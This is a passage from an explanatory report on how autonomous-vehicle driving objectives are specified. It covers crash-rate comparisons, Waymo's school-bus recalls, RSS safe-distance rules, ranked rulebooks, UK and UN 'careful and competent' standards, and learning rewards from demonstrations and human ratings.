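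Independent evidence supports the general claim. The insurance-institute study by Teoh and colleagues, which found that Waymos seldom rear-end other cars, also calculated overall crash rates. It compared 50 million miles of Waymo driving between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* gives the results:

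| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| All four | 68% lower |

Crashes that caused an injury were 81% less frequent, and crashes involving only one vehicle were 85% less frequent.

The researchers started with 736 reported Waymo crashes, judged 22% serious enough to have been reported to the police, and counted 64 that happened while the car was driving itself. About half of all crashes go unreported to the police, so the human crash rate omits many crashes that would have counted against a Waymo. The study therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage.

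The Austin figure is based on very little driving, and one or two crashes may account for it. The data end nine months before the first known school bus pass, so the figure doesn't reflect those incidents. The study also excluded freeways, so it can't show how safely Waymos drive on them.

Rivers cites a newer figure from Waymo itself, a 95% reduction in serious crashes, from a September 2026 report, but doesn't explain how the company calculated it. Waymo describes its comparison group as statistically comparable human benchmarks. The choice of benchmark can change such a figure considerably, but is unlikely to turn a reduction this large into an increase. Teoh cautions that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

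### How a car can crash less and still get the bus wrong

Crash rates average over all driving, so they barely reflect how a car behaves around stopped school buses, which make up a tiny part of it. The 12 citations in Waymo's recall filing fell within about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at around two million miles a week, or 14 million miles over that period. At the rates in the insurance-institute study, human drivers would have had roughly 56 crashes in that distance and Waymos roughly 18. If all 12 cited passes had also ended in crashes, Waymo's total would have been 30, still 46% below the human figure. The company could then have correctly reported that its cars crashed far less than people, even though 12 crashes beside school buses would have been a national scandal.

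None of those passes ended in a crash. Usually no child steps out at the wrong moment, and if one does, a Waymo's sensors and fast braking give it a good chance of stopping. Waymo noted in the recall filing that the systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its cars drove past the buses. But cars must wait for a stopped school bus because a child may appear too late for any braking to help.

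In the Santa Monica crash, there were reasons to slow down before the nine-year-old ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Quick reactions can usually make up for missing such cues, so a low crash rate doesn't distinguish a driver who notices them from one who only brakes quickly.

People miss these cues too, as the five drivers who passed the same Austin bus did. A fair comparison would need the share of stopped school buses that Waymos and human drivers each pass. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses, but the filing doesn't include the figures.

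Human mistakes are also more independent of each other. When one driver misunderstands a row of cones, the next may well understand it. Waymos share their software, so a layout that misleads one is likely to mislead the next. This may be why seven of them drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day.

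## Writing caution as rules: safe-distance formulas, ranked rules and legal standards

Waymo used recalls to change its cars' rules one at a time, after the cars had already driven past school buses and between cones. Some engineers have instead tried to write down in advance what a careful driver must do, so that nobody has to choose a numerical weight to balance caution against delay. Britain and the United Nations are attempting something similar with legal standards written in words.

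### Five rules and a distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, comes from three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They reduced it to five rules for drivers:

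- Don't run into the car in front.
- Don't cut in dangerously.
- Don't force your way through because you have priority.
- Slow down where you can't see far.
- Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

A car that follows these rules should never cause a crash, but it may still be in one. If it is surrounded by other cars on a busy highway, it can't escape when they swerve into it.

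Such rules are appealing partly because engineers can prove things about them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted cars that cause at most one death per billion hours of driving. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, while Waymo's fleet has driven a little over 200 million. The testing would also have to start over with every change to the planning software.

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum distance:

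*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car in front. The response time *ρ* is how long the car behind takes to start braking, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that, it brakes at *b* or harder. *B* is the assumed maximum braking of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

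The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as *B* allows while the car behind is still speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward while it stops.

When the gap is shorter than *d*, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. After the response time, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stopped, it must not start moving.

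The proof that this works is short. Two cars can't collide without first coming dangerously close. At the moment they do, the rear car still has just enough room to stop, even if the front car brakes at *B*. So either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without touching anything, and the same argument applies the next time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways distances. They can check each pair of cars separately, so the number of cars doesn't matter. If every driver on a multi-lane road complies, there are no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the following-distance part with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

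The proof covers only planning and assumes that the car knows where the others are, so it rules out just one kind of specification failure. It also fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. Parked cars satisfy every rule, so the car still needs an objective that rewards making progress. *Vision Zero* (2019), a follow-up, describes RSS as a "safety seal" for the car's decisions. Designers can have the planner pursue speed and comfort however they like, as long as it stays within the limits.

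### Where the judgement went

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, about 56 mph. The response time is 1 second, the rear car might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the front car might brake at 8. If the rear car's designers assume it will brake at 4, the minimum distance is

25 + 1 + 27² / 8 − 25² / 16 ≈ 78 metres

or 3.1 seconds of driving. If they assume it will brake at 6, the third term falls from 91 metres to 61 and the minimum distance is 48 metres, or 1.9 seconds. Other assumptions move it further:

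| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at up to | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 78 m (3.1 s) |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m (1.9 s) |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m (1.2 s) |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | no limit | 87 m (3.5 s) |

People in dense traffic drive much closer together than 78 metres. Highway engineers estimate that a freeway lane can carry a little over 2,000 cars an hour at this speed, which implies an average gap of about 1.5 seconds, or 37 metres. With 78-metre gaps the lane would carry about 1,100 cars an hour, and with 48-metre gaps about 1,700.

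If a car keeps 78 metres in such traffic, other drivers will also move into the gap. Under RSS, a driver who cuts in too close is at fault, but the car behind must still restore a safe distance. So the car drops back and opens another gap, which other drivers fill too.

Changing lanes is harder still, because the car needs a safe distance to the vehicle ahead and must leave one for the vehicle behind, about 160 metres of clear lane in total. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were aware of this kind of problem. They reject any reading of "careful" that lets a car change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic. Yet cautious enough parameters can still leave the car as stuck as a planner with the freezing robot problem.

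The earlier cost function had a weight *w* that set how much delay the car would accept for a longer gap. RSS has no such weight, but choosing *b* settles much of the same trade-off. The no-crash theorem holds whether *b* is 4 or 6, so it gives no reason to prefer either value. Setting *b* to 6 also has a drawback, because the car must then brake that hard whenever the gap becomes dangerous, with passengers on board and somebody following.

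*B*, the front car's maximum braking, is a guess about another driver's car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these numbers means trading safety against usefulness. With no limit on the front car's braking, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, perhaps with different ones for robots and people, or for wet and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

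### A standard for assumptions

The engineering association IEEE addressed these assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022. A slide in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) shows a car approaching a pedestrian at the side of the road. The example raises the question of whether a human driver would expect this person to jump into the road at any moment or would rely on experience of what pedestrians usually do.

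The car's speed depends heavily on which pedestrians it assumes might step into the road. With a one-second response and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 10 metres only if it is travelling below about 14 mph, and within 5 metres only below about 8 mph. It would have to crawl down every shopping street if it assumed that everyone on the pavement might step out, but it would pass a school at the speed limit if it assumed that nobody would.

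IEEE 2846 sets out a minimum list of assumptions that developers have to consider about how other road users may reasonably be expected to behave when they build a safety model such as RSS. Developers choose the values for these assumptions separately. IEEE (2024) published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, with approaches for finding values that suit a given scene, updating them as the scene changes and checking the result.

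Writing down the assumptions is useful because an investigator can then ask a company what it assumed about a child beside a parked van. That question is much easier to answer than what a weight of 50 on steering was supposed to mean. But two companies could consider the same list of assumptions and still choose following distances of 78 and 48 metres.

### Ranking the rules

Rules can also conflict, and RSS covers only safety. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a method for handling conflicts that they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy.

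In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that measures how badly a drive breaks it, with zero meaning full compliance. The degree of violation matters because cars sometimes have to break rules. If a speed-limit rule only records whether the car ever exceeded 45 km/h, a car that has done so once has no further reason to slow down. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the energy transferred to human bodies. A car with that rule would brake even when it could no longer avoid the crash, which Uber's car in Tempe was not designed to do.

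The designers then arrange the rules by priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. When the rules form a single ranked list, this means comparing the drives on the top rule first and moving down only if they tie.

The order can also be partial, with some pairs of rules left unranked. Censi and colleagues give the example of a stationary vehicle blocking part of the lane. The top rule is to avoid getting stuck behind it. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles come next, unranked against each other, and keeping the path short comes last. This rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past inside the lane or cross the lane boundary. When the researchers ranked clearance above lane-keeping, their planner crossed the boundary. When they reversed the order, it stayed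 in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

Wang objected that weighted sums always produce an answer, even when a person would hesitate. With a partial order, designers can at least leave rules unranked when they haven't decided between them. But the car still has to act, and developers at nuTonomy added priorities until every choice had an answer.

### A cyclist and a solid line

Ranking gets harder when the obstacle is moving. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The opposite lane is empty. The car should leave 1.5 metres when it passes, and these are its options, with invented numbers:

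| Option | Clearance missing | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 60 s |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0.8 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 | 5 s | 0 |

If the rules rank clearance first, then staying inside the line, then avoiding delay, the car stays behind the cyclist. It would stay there even for an hour, because under this ranking no delay, however long, justifies a moment over the line. If avoiding delay ranks above staying inside the line, the car crosses, which most drivers would think sensible here. But it would also cross to save one second behind a cyclist who was about to turn off. If clearance ranks last, the car squeezes past the cyclist, which is the worst of the three outcomes.

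People want the car to cross the line when the delay is long enough. An engineer can get this by writing a delay rule that counts only the seconds beyond the first 30 and ranking it above the rule against crossing the line. The car then waits behind a cyclist who is turning off and overtakes one who isn't. But someone had to choose the 30 seconds, which is much like setting a weight.

Britain's Highway Code has a similar cut-off. Drivers may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist only if the road is clear and the cyclist is travelling at 10 mph or less, so they have to wait behind one travelling at 12 mph.

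In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put a very similar case to 18 specialists in automated driving. The car is behind a cyclist going half as fast, the road has solid double yellow lines, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, depending on the circumstances. From these interviews, the researchers developed a framework that lets a car break a rule, within limits, when there is a good enough reason.

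The group was small, and the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts. Still, the participants' answers are more consistent with putting safety above every other rule than with ranking those other rules in a strict order.

### What a ranking settles

In most of the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked, a car could earn enough points for progress to make up for a crash. In a rulebook that ranks safety first, no amount of progress can make up for a worse collision, and nobody has to decide how many metres of lane drift equal one injury. The ranking is also easy to read and change. Waymo's fix for the school-bus defect in effect changed the ranking, so that its cars no longer prioritised getting out of the way over staying stopped.

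Censi and colleagues also use the structure to adapt a car to different places. A shared rulebook can hold the rules that apply everywhere, with local rules added for each country. The car can learn some lower-ranked details from local driving, such as how much room people leave beside a parked car, without compromising the safety rules ranked above them.

Ranking rules strictly causes trouble when the planner isn't certain what will happen, because it then has to choose between risks rather than known outcomes. If the top rule is to minimise the expected injury to people, the planner must take a path with even a one-in-a-billion lower chance of injury, however long it takes. On most days, this rule would keep the car parked. An engineer can avoid this by treating risks below some level as zero, but that level then determines how cautious the car is.

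People can also disagree about how to rank the rules. Censi and colleagues tested a scene in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead and the car can't stop in time. One is driving towards the car on the wrong side of the road, and the other is in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because that gave the car more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ranked above avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed. A company's lawyers might prefer the ranking based on fault, while the people in the vehicles might prefer the slower collision.

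Censi and colleagues think such choices should not be left to engineers. They put human safety at the top but regard the order of the other rule groups as open for discussion. They want a public debate, followed by national or global regulation that sets the priorities concerning safety and liability.

nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules, but the researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Even a list that long would cover only situations that somebody had thought of, and it might well leave out a police car weaving across a Californian freeway.

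### "Careful and competent"

Lawmakers have mostly avoided writing such a list. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise a self-driving car if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone watching the road. Safely means "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. A car might meet these standards on motorways but not in city centres.

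The Act requires the transport secretary to clarify "acceptably safe" by writing a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with the cars than without them. "Careful and competent" is already the British legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

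The statement is still a draft. The department published it for consultation on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Both Houses of Parliament have to approve it, and the government can't authorise any car under the Act until they do.

The draft contains ten principles, including that cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave in ways other people understand, and respond to instructions from the emergency services. The principle about traffic law mentions roadworks only as an example of a temporary restriction, though Waymo's closed-lane recalls suggest that roadworks deserve more attention.

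In Censi and colleagues' terms, the draft is a rulebook with no order of priority yet. In the example of the cyclist and the solid line, the principle about traffic law favours waiting, and the one about being considerate to cyclists rules out squeezing past. Nothing in the draft covers how long drivers queuing behind the car should have to wait.

The department also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce meaningful statistics, the right benchmark would vary with the type of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash figures also arrive too late, because the government has to decide whether to authorise a car before it has driven much.

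Examiners will therefore assess how the cars behave. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to self-driving cars. The agencies will use it first for pilot services, and the department expects it to support full authorisation later. Companies can submit evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

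Participants in the department's workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but they readily described careful driving as behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, but industry respondents replied that nobody had defined one or could measure it. The trade body ITS UK supports the draft, calling it "a strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

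### The UN regulation

The United Nations uses almost the same words in its draft regulation on automated driving, which, as quoted in *Automated vehicles*, requires systems to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation covers systems that carry out the whole driving task within set limits, including those that hand control back to a person when they reach those limits. A parallel global technical regulation has the same technical basis.

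Draft Regulation 185 is not yet in force, though some press reports have treated it as if it were. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

At a UN meeting in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that compliance under the drafts depends less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after the cars are on sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe enough. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), contrasts this approach with prescribing a single performance figure.

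Authorities will audit the safety management system, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. Manufacturers must also keep reporting on how the cars perform, and each car must store safety data for investigators (UN News, 2026).

The regulation doesn't define the competent and careful driver precisely, so manufacturers may have to define it themselves. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it had worked out and applied the concept. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver or with a set of behaviours.

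Earlier UN guidelines include reference drivers, which are numerical models of a competent and careful driver, for three emergencies: a car cutting in, a car leaving the lane and revealing something ahead, and a leading car braking. Assessors can compare a self-driving car with these models on measures such as following gap and time to collision. Suryana and colleagues point out that the three emergencies are ethically easy cases, because everybody involved benefits if the car avoids a crash. The models don't cover what to do behind a cyclist, where one person's safety conflicts with another's time.

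### Judging afterwards

A good argument for leaving the standard open is that someone who judges a drive afterwards knows the whole scene and doesn't need to have foreseen it. A court could decide that a car drove carelessly when it tried to pass a police car holding back traffic, even if no legislator had heard of the manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who would prefer a formula, accept that the norms behind the duty of care change over time and that courts clarify them case by case. The British statement can also change, because once Parliament has approved the first version, a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

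Publishing a number would also encourage companies to treat it as a target. If the law required a two-second gap, a car could comply by keeping exactly two seconds on ice, where a careful driver would leave more room.

The "careful and competent" standard, though, doesn't give engineers the score that a planner needs for each path. A court rules months or years later, on one drive, and may not explain what the car should have done two seconds earlier. Engineers therefore still have to write a proxy for the standard, without knowing whether a regulator will accept the driving it produces. That uncertainty could make companies more careful, or it could lead them to build cars that stop whenever a situation is unclear, as Waymo's have sometimes done.

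Judging carelessness after the fact is also riskier with a fleet that shares its software than with one human driver, because thousands of cars may repeat the same mistake for months before a regulator finds that the software drives carelessly.

However, the standard could be used to judge the car's driving instead of serving as its objective. A driving examiner can fail a bad driver without being able to write down a formula for good driving. Similarly, a company could optimise whatever proxy it liked, and independent examiners could judge the results. This works only if the examiners' scenes differ from those the company trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers can fit a system to a set of test scenarios, so that it passes them without driving well elsewhere. A learner driver can also memorise a test route, but a car company can rehearse every known route millions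 of times.

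## Learning the objective from human drivers, raters and spoken requests

Engineers can also build people's judgement of driving into the objective itself. Someone who can't write a formula for good driving can still demonstrate it, pick the better of two drives or tell the car to be careful. Software can then search for a reward that fits what they did or said.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as their example of a task whose reward is hard to specify. They could drive competently but doubted that they could write down a reward for "driving well". A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and the kerb, a slight preference for one lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often, and a reward function would need an exact weight for each. They suggested that a driver's true reward might be "personal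 happiness", which is easy to say but hard to calculate from the positions of cars.

### From a drive to a set of weights

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the driving and searches for a reward that would explain it. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known attributes, so that

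return = *w*₁ × (total of attribute 1) + *w*₂ × (total of attribute 2) + …

If two policies produce the same totals on average, they earn the same return whatever the weights are. The software can therefore match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's weights, as long as it matches the totals. It does so in five steps:

1. Record the expert and add up each attribute.
2. Pick any policy to start with, and add up its attributes too.
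3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Train a new policy to earn as much as possible under those weights, and add up its attributes.
5. Return to step 3, and stop when the margin is close to zero.

At that point, at least one of the policies performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's true weights, whatever they are. Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure stops after a limited number of rounds, but they stress that it may never find those weights.

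"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on a simulated three-lane highway. The car drove at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles, some deliberately bad, for two minutes each. The software used 15 features, covering the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. After 30 iterations, the researchers inspected the resulting policies and chose one for each style.

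| Style demonstrated | Time in collision: human / learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | +0.009 |

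The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collisions, but one aimed at other cars and the other just stayed in its lane. The inferred weights reflect this difference, which crash counts alone would not show.

The weights would still make a poor objective for a real car. For the first driver, they penalize a tenth of a second in collision about as much as two tenths of a second on the right verge instead of in the right lane, ignoring the attributes for cars that are merely close. This penalty is enough to reproduce the driving in a simulator where the car carries on after a crash.

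### What recorded driving leaves undecided

In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft, Koev (2026) points out that infinitely many reward functions are consistent with the same driving behavior. One of them gives zero reward for everything, which makes every policy optimal.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a widely used way to narrow the choice, which its developers designed for noisy and imperfect records of real driving. It treats the driver as somebody who usually, but not always, picks a good path:

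P(path) ∝ exp(return of the path)

The software then looks for the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable. A reward of zero fits badly, because it makes driving into a wall as likely as staying on the road.

This still can't make up for a missing attribute. Suppose the recordings show a driver who correctly merges from the ramp and waits behind the school bus in the two scenes from the earlier example. The merge fits any gap weight *w* below 4, and the wait fits any *w* above 30. The formula gives 17, the value that makes the two choices together most probable. A car with that weight does the opposite of what the driver did in both scenes, staying on the ramp and driving past the bus.

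Real recordings contain far more merges than stopped school buses. With a hundred merges for each stopped bus, the best-fitting weight falls to about 0.9, and the car merges correctly but still passes the stopped bus.

Adding an attribute for the school bus would solve this, as it did when an engineer wrote the cost function by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights, but somebody still has to choose the attributes. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss stays small if the attributes miss only a small part of the true reward, but the safety of a child beside a bus is not a small part. A neural network that takes in the whole scene, like Aurora's, could learn to respond to the bus without a hand-chosen attribute. It would need enough examples to learn that the flashing lights matter, rather than the yellow paint.

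People also drive badly at times, so a reward fitted to drivers who speed or pass stopped school buses will include some of their faults as if they were preferences.

Recorded traffic also mixes calm drivers with aggressive ones. Koev warns that a single reward fitted to both tends to become an arbitrary average or to favour one group. If half the drivers at a junction go first and half give way, a car with the average reward may hesitate in the middle, even though no driver in the data did. Koev's method scores the car's own progress and its effect on its neighbours separately, then pushes the learned reward towards a balance the designer picks. The method worked in grid worlds and at a simulated junction, but only with artificial drivers. The designer still has to decide how considerate the car should be, as with the courtesy weight.

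Dangerous scenes are rare even in huge collections of driving data. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult situations, such as cyclists losing control or people in uniform directing traffic. Automatic filters kept about 0.1% of the miles, and human checkers then cut that to 0.03% of the total, or roughly 2,000 miles.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

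A car that learns from its owner learns how the owner drives, which may not be how the owner wants to be driven. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator.

In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In the second, the students rode as passengers through parts of the course in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that they wouldn't recognise it. The students rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers gave every style a defensiveness score, based on measurements such as following distance and speed through turns.

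Nine of the 15 students preferred someone else's style on at least one of the four test tasks. On average, the students preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own (p = .012). But 80% to 93% of them, depending on the task, preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and 46% to 67% were wrong about which style was closest. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated strongly with that of the style they thought was theirs (r = .86). The style they thought was theirs correlated much more weakly with their actual style (r = .40).

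One student rode behind a recording of their own lane change and said it "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one task the average preferred style was more aggressive than the students' own. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car would need information about both the situation and the passenger. The study was small, most of the students were under 25, and the simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the braking. The students could choose only among the styles on offer, and may have preferred a different one.

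The result still undermines the simplest use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a car copies its owner's driving. Asking owners to describe their style wouldn't work well either, since many don't know what it is. They can say which ride they liked, but that preference doesn't account for other road users, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

### Why copying fell short

A simpler approach skips the reward and trains a network to predict what a human driver would do next. The network still has an objective, which is to match the recorded action, but this objective penalises an error of ten centimetres towards a parked car as much as the same error away from it. Small errors also add up. Once the car has drifted to a position that no driver in the recordings reached, the recordings contain little guidance on how to get back.

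By 2022 Waymo researchers had measured the problem on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained cars to maximise

return on a simple reward + *λ* × (log-probability of the recorded human actions)

The reward covered only safety. It took away points when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and more the closer it got. The car had to learn everything else about good driving by imitation. The researchers compared four methods on ten-second scenes in simulation, counting a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road. They picked out the hardest scenes with a classifier that predicted collisions and near misses.

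| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Copying plus reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it did no better than that method and covered less distance. Slower driving may explain part of the gain, but not all of it, because the cars trained on the reward alone drove even more slowly and failed more often.

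The researchers then sorted 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of the better imitation method by type. Sideswipes fell from 16 with imitation to 8 with the combined method, and cases of the car leaving the road fell from 8 to 2. But crashes in which the car had strayed into another lane rose from none to 7. The reward had no term for lanes. Other vehicles also hit the combined method's car more often, 15 times against 6. Those vehicles replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, so some of these crashes might not happen on a real road.

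A small reward for progress got the cars further without making them much less safe, but a large one caused more failures. Lu and colleagues also had to choose *λ* by trial and error. Imitation left engineers with fewer weights to set, but they still had to set some.

Later research did the reverse, using mostly trial and error and very little human driving. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) starts from the problem that the reward behind human driving is unclear. Its cars learn through self-play with a simple reward and a penalty for behaving differently from a network that imitates human drivers.

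In 2026, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* scaled this up. The reward is +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A car could earn the full reward while driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so human recordings are needed to rule out such habits. In tests among replayed human traffic, cars trained without recordings caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes, compared with 0.7% for cars trained with 30 minutes of recorded driving. A network trained mainly by imitation on the full 52-day dataset caused a collision in 1.6% of scenes.

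Training with the recordings made some results worse. Cars trained with 30 minutes of recordings left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for cars trained with none. With only 10 minutes, total collisions rose, although fewer were the car's fault.

The penalty stands in for the conventions people follow on the road, but half an hour of driving shows only the common ones. That half hour may well include no stopped school bus. If so, a car loses no reward for passing one at a safe distance, and the imitating network's prediction of what a person would have done is only a guess.

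### Comparing and rating drives

Demonstrations are least useful in the scenes where mistakes are most dangerous, because few drivers have ever been in them. Aurora uses the maximum entropy method to fit its ranking function to expert driving. Bagnell writes that annotators label virtual tests where expert driving is missing or uninformative, and that the company can also learn from choices between two options. Aurora keeps its fixed rules for the rarest cases because even an expert may get these wrong the first time. One rule stops the truck from avoiding a predicted collision by causing another.

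The usual way to learn from comparisons gives each path a score and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Software adjusts the scores until they predict the annotators' answers. People can compare drives they couldn't have driven themselves, which helps with rare scenes. But the scores reflect what looks right to annotators, who may watch a truck on a screen without feeling it brake. Bagnell's post gives no results, so outsiders can't tell how well the labels apply to real driving.

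Waymo has published more detail about ratings in a dataset for outside researchers. Many driving benchmarks score a path by its distance from the one the recorded car took. Xu and colleagues consider this a poor measure because a scene often has several good paths. If the recorded car passed a fallen scooter on the left, a path that passes it safely on the right gets a bad score, and a path that runs over the scooter scores better because it is closer to the recording. WayNet, one of the systems that outside teams submitted, was among the closest to the recorded paths but ranked below most of the others on raters' judgements.

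The dataset contains 4,021 difficult scenes. In each one that they rate, trained raters find the moment when the car has to make a decision, then pick three possible paths for the next five seconds. At least one has to be good. Every path starts with 10 points and loses some for each kind of fault:

| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 |
| Illegal | 2 |
| Slow to react | 2 |
| Brakes needlessly | 1 |
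| Inefficient, for instance hesitant | 1 |

Raters may take off more when a path has several faults at once.

To score a new system, the software compares its path with the three rated ones after three seconds and after five. A path close enough to a rated one gets that path's rating. At normal speeds, close enough means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways after three seconds, and nearly twice that after five. Outside those limits the score drops quickly:

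score = rating × 0.1^(distance beyond the limit ÷ the limit)

The software takes the best match of the three, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

The raters' deductions are also weights. A path that brakes needlessly and hesitates loses as many points as a path with one safety fault, unless the rater decides otherwise. The minimum score of 4 matters more, because a path that hits somebody gets the same score as a harmless path that no rater thought of.

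Suppose a system has to choose between driving on and braking without knowing whether a person is hidden ahead. If nobody is there, driving on scores 10 and braking scores 8. If someone is there, driving on scores 4 and braking scores 10. Driving on has the higher average score whenever the chance of a hidden person is below one in four, so a system that optimised this score perfectly would take risks that no rater would accept.

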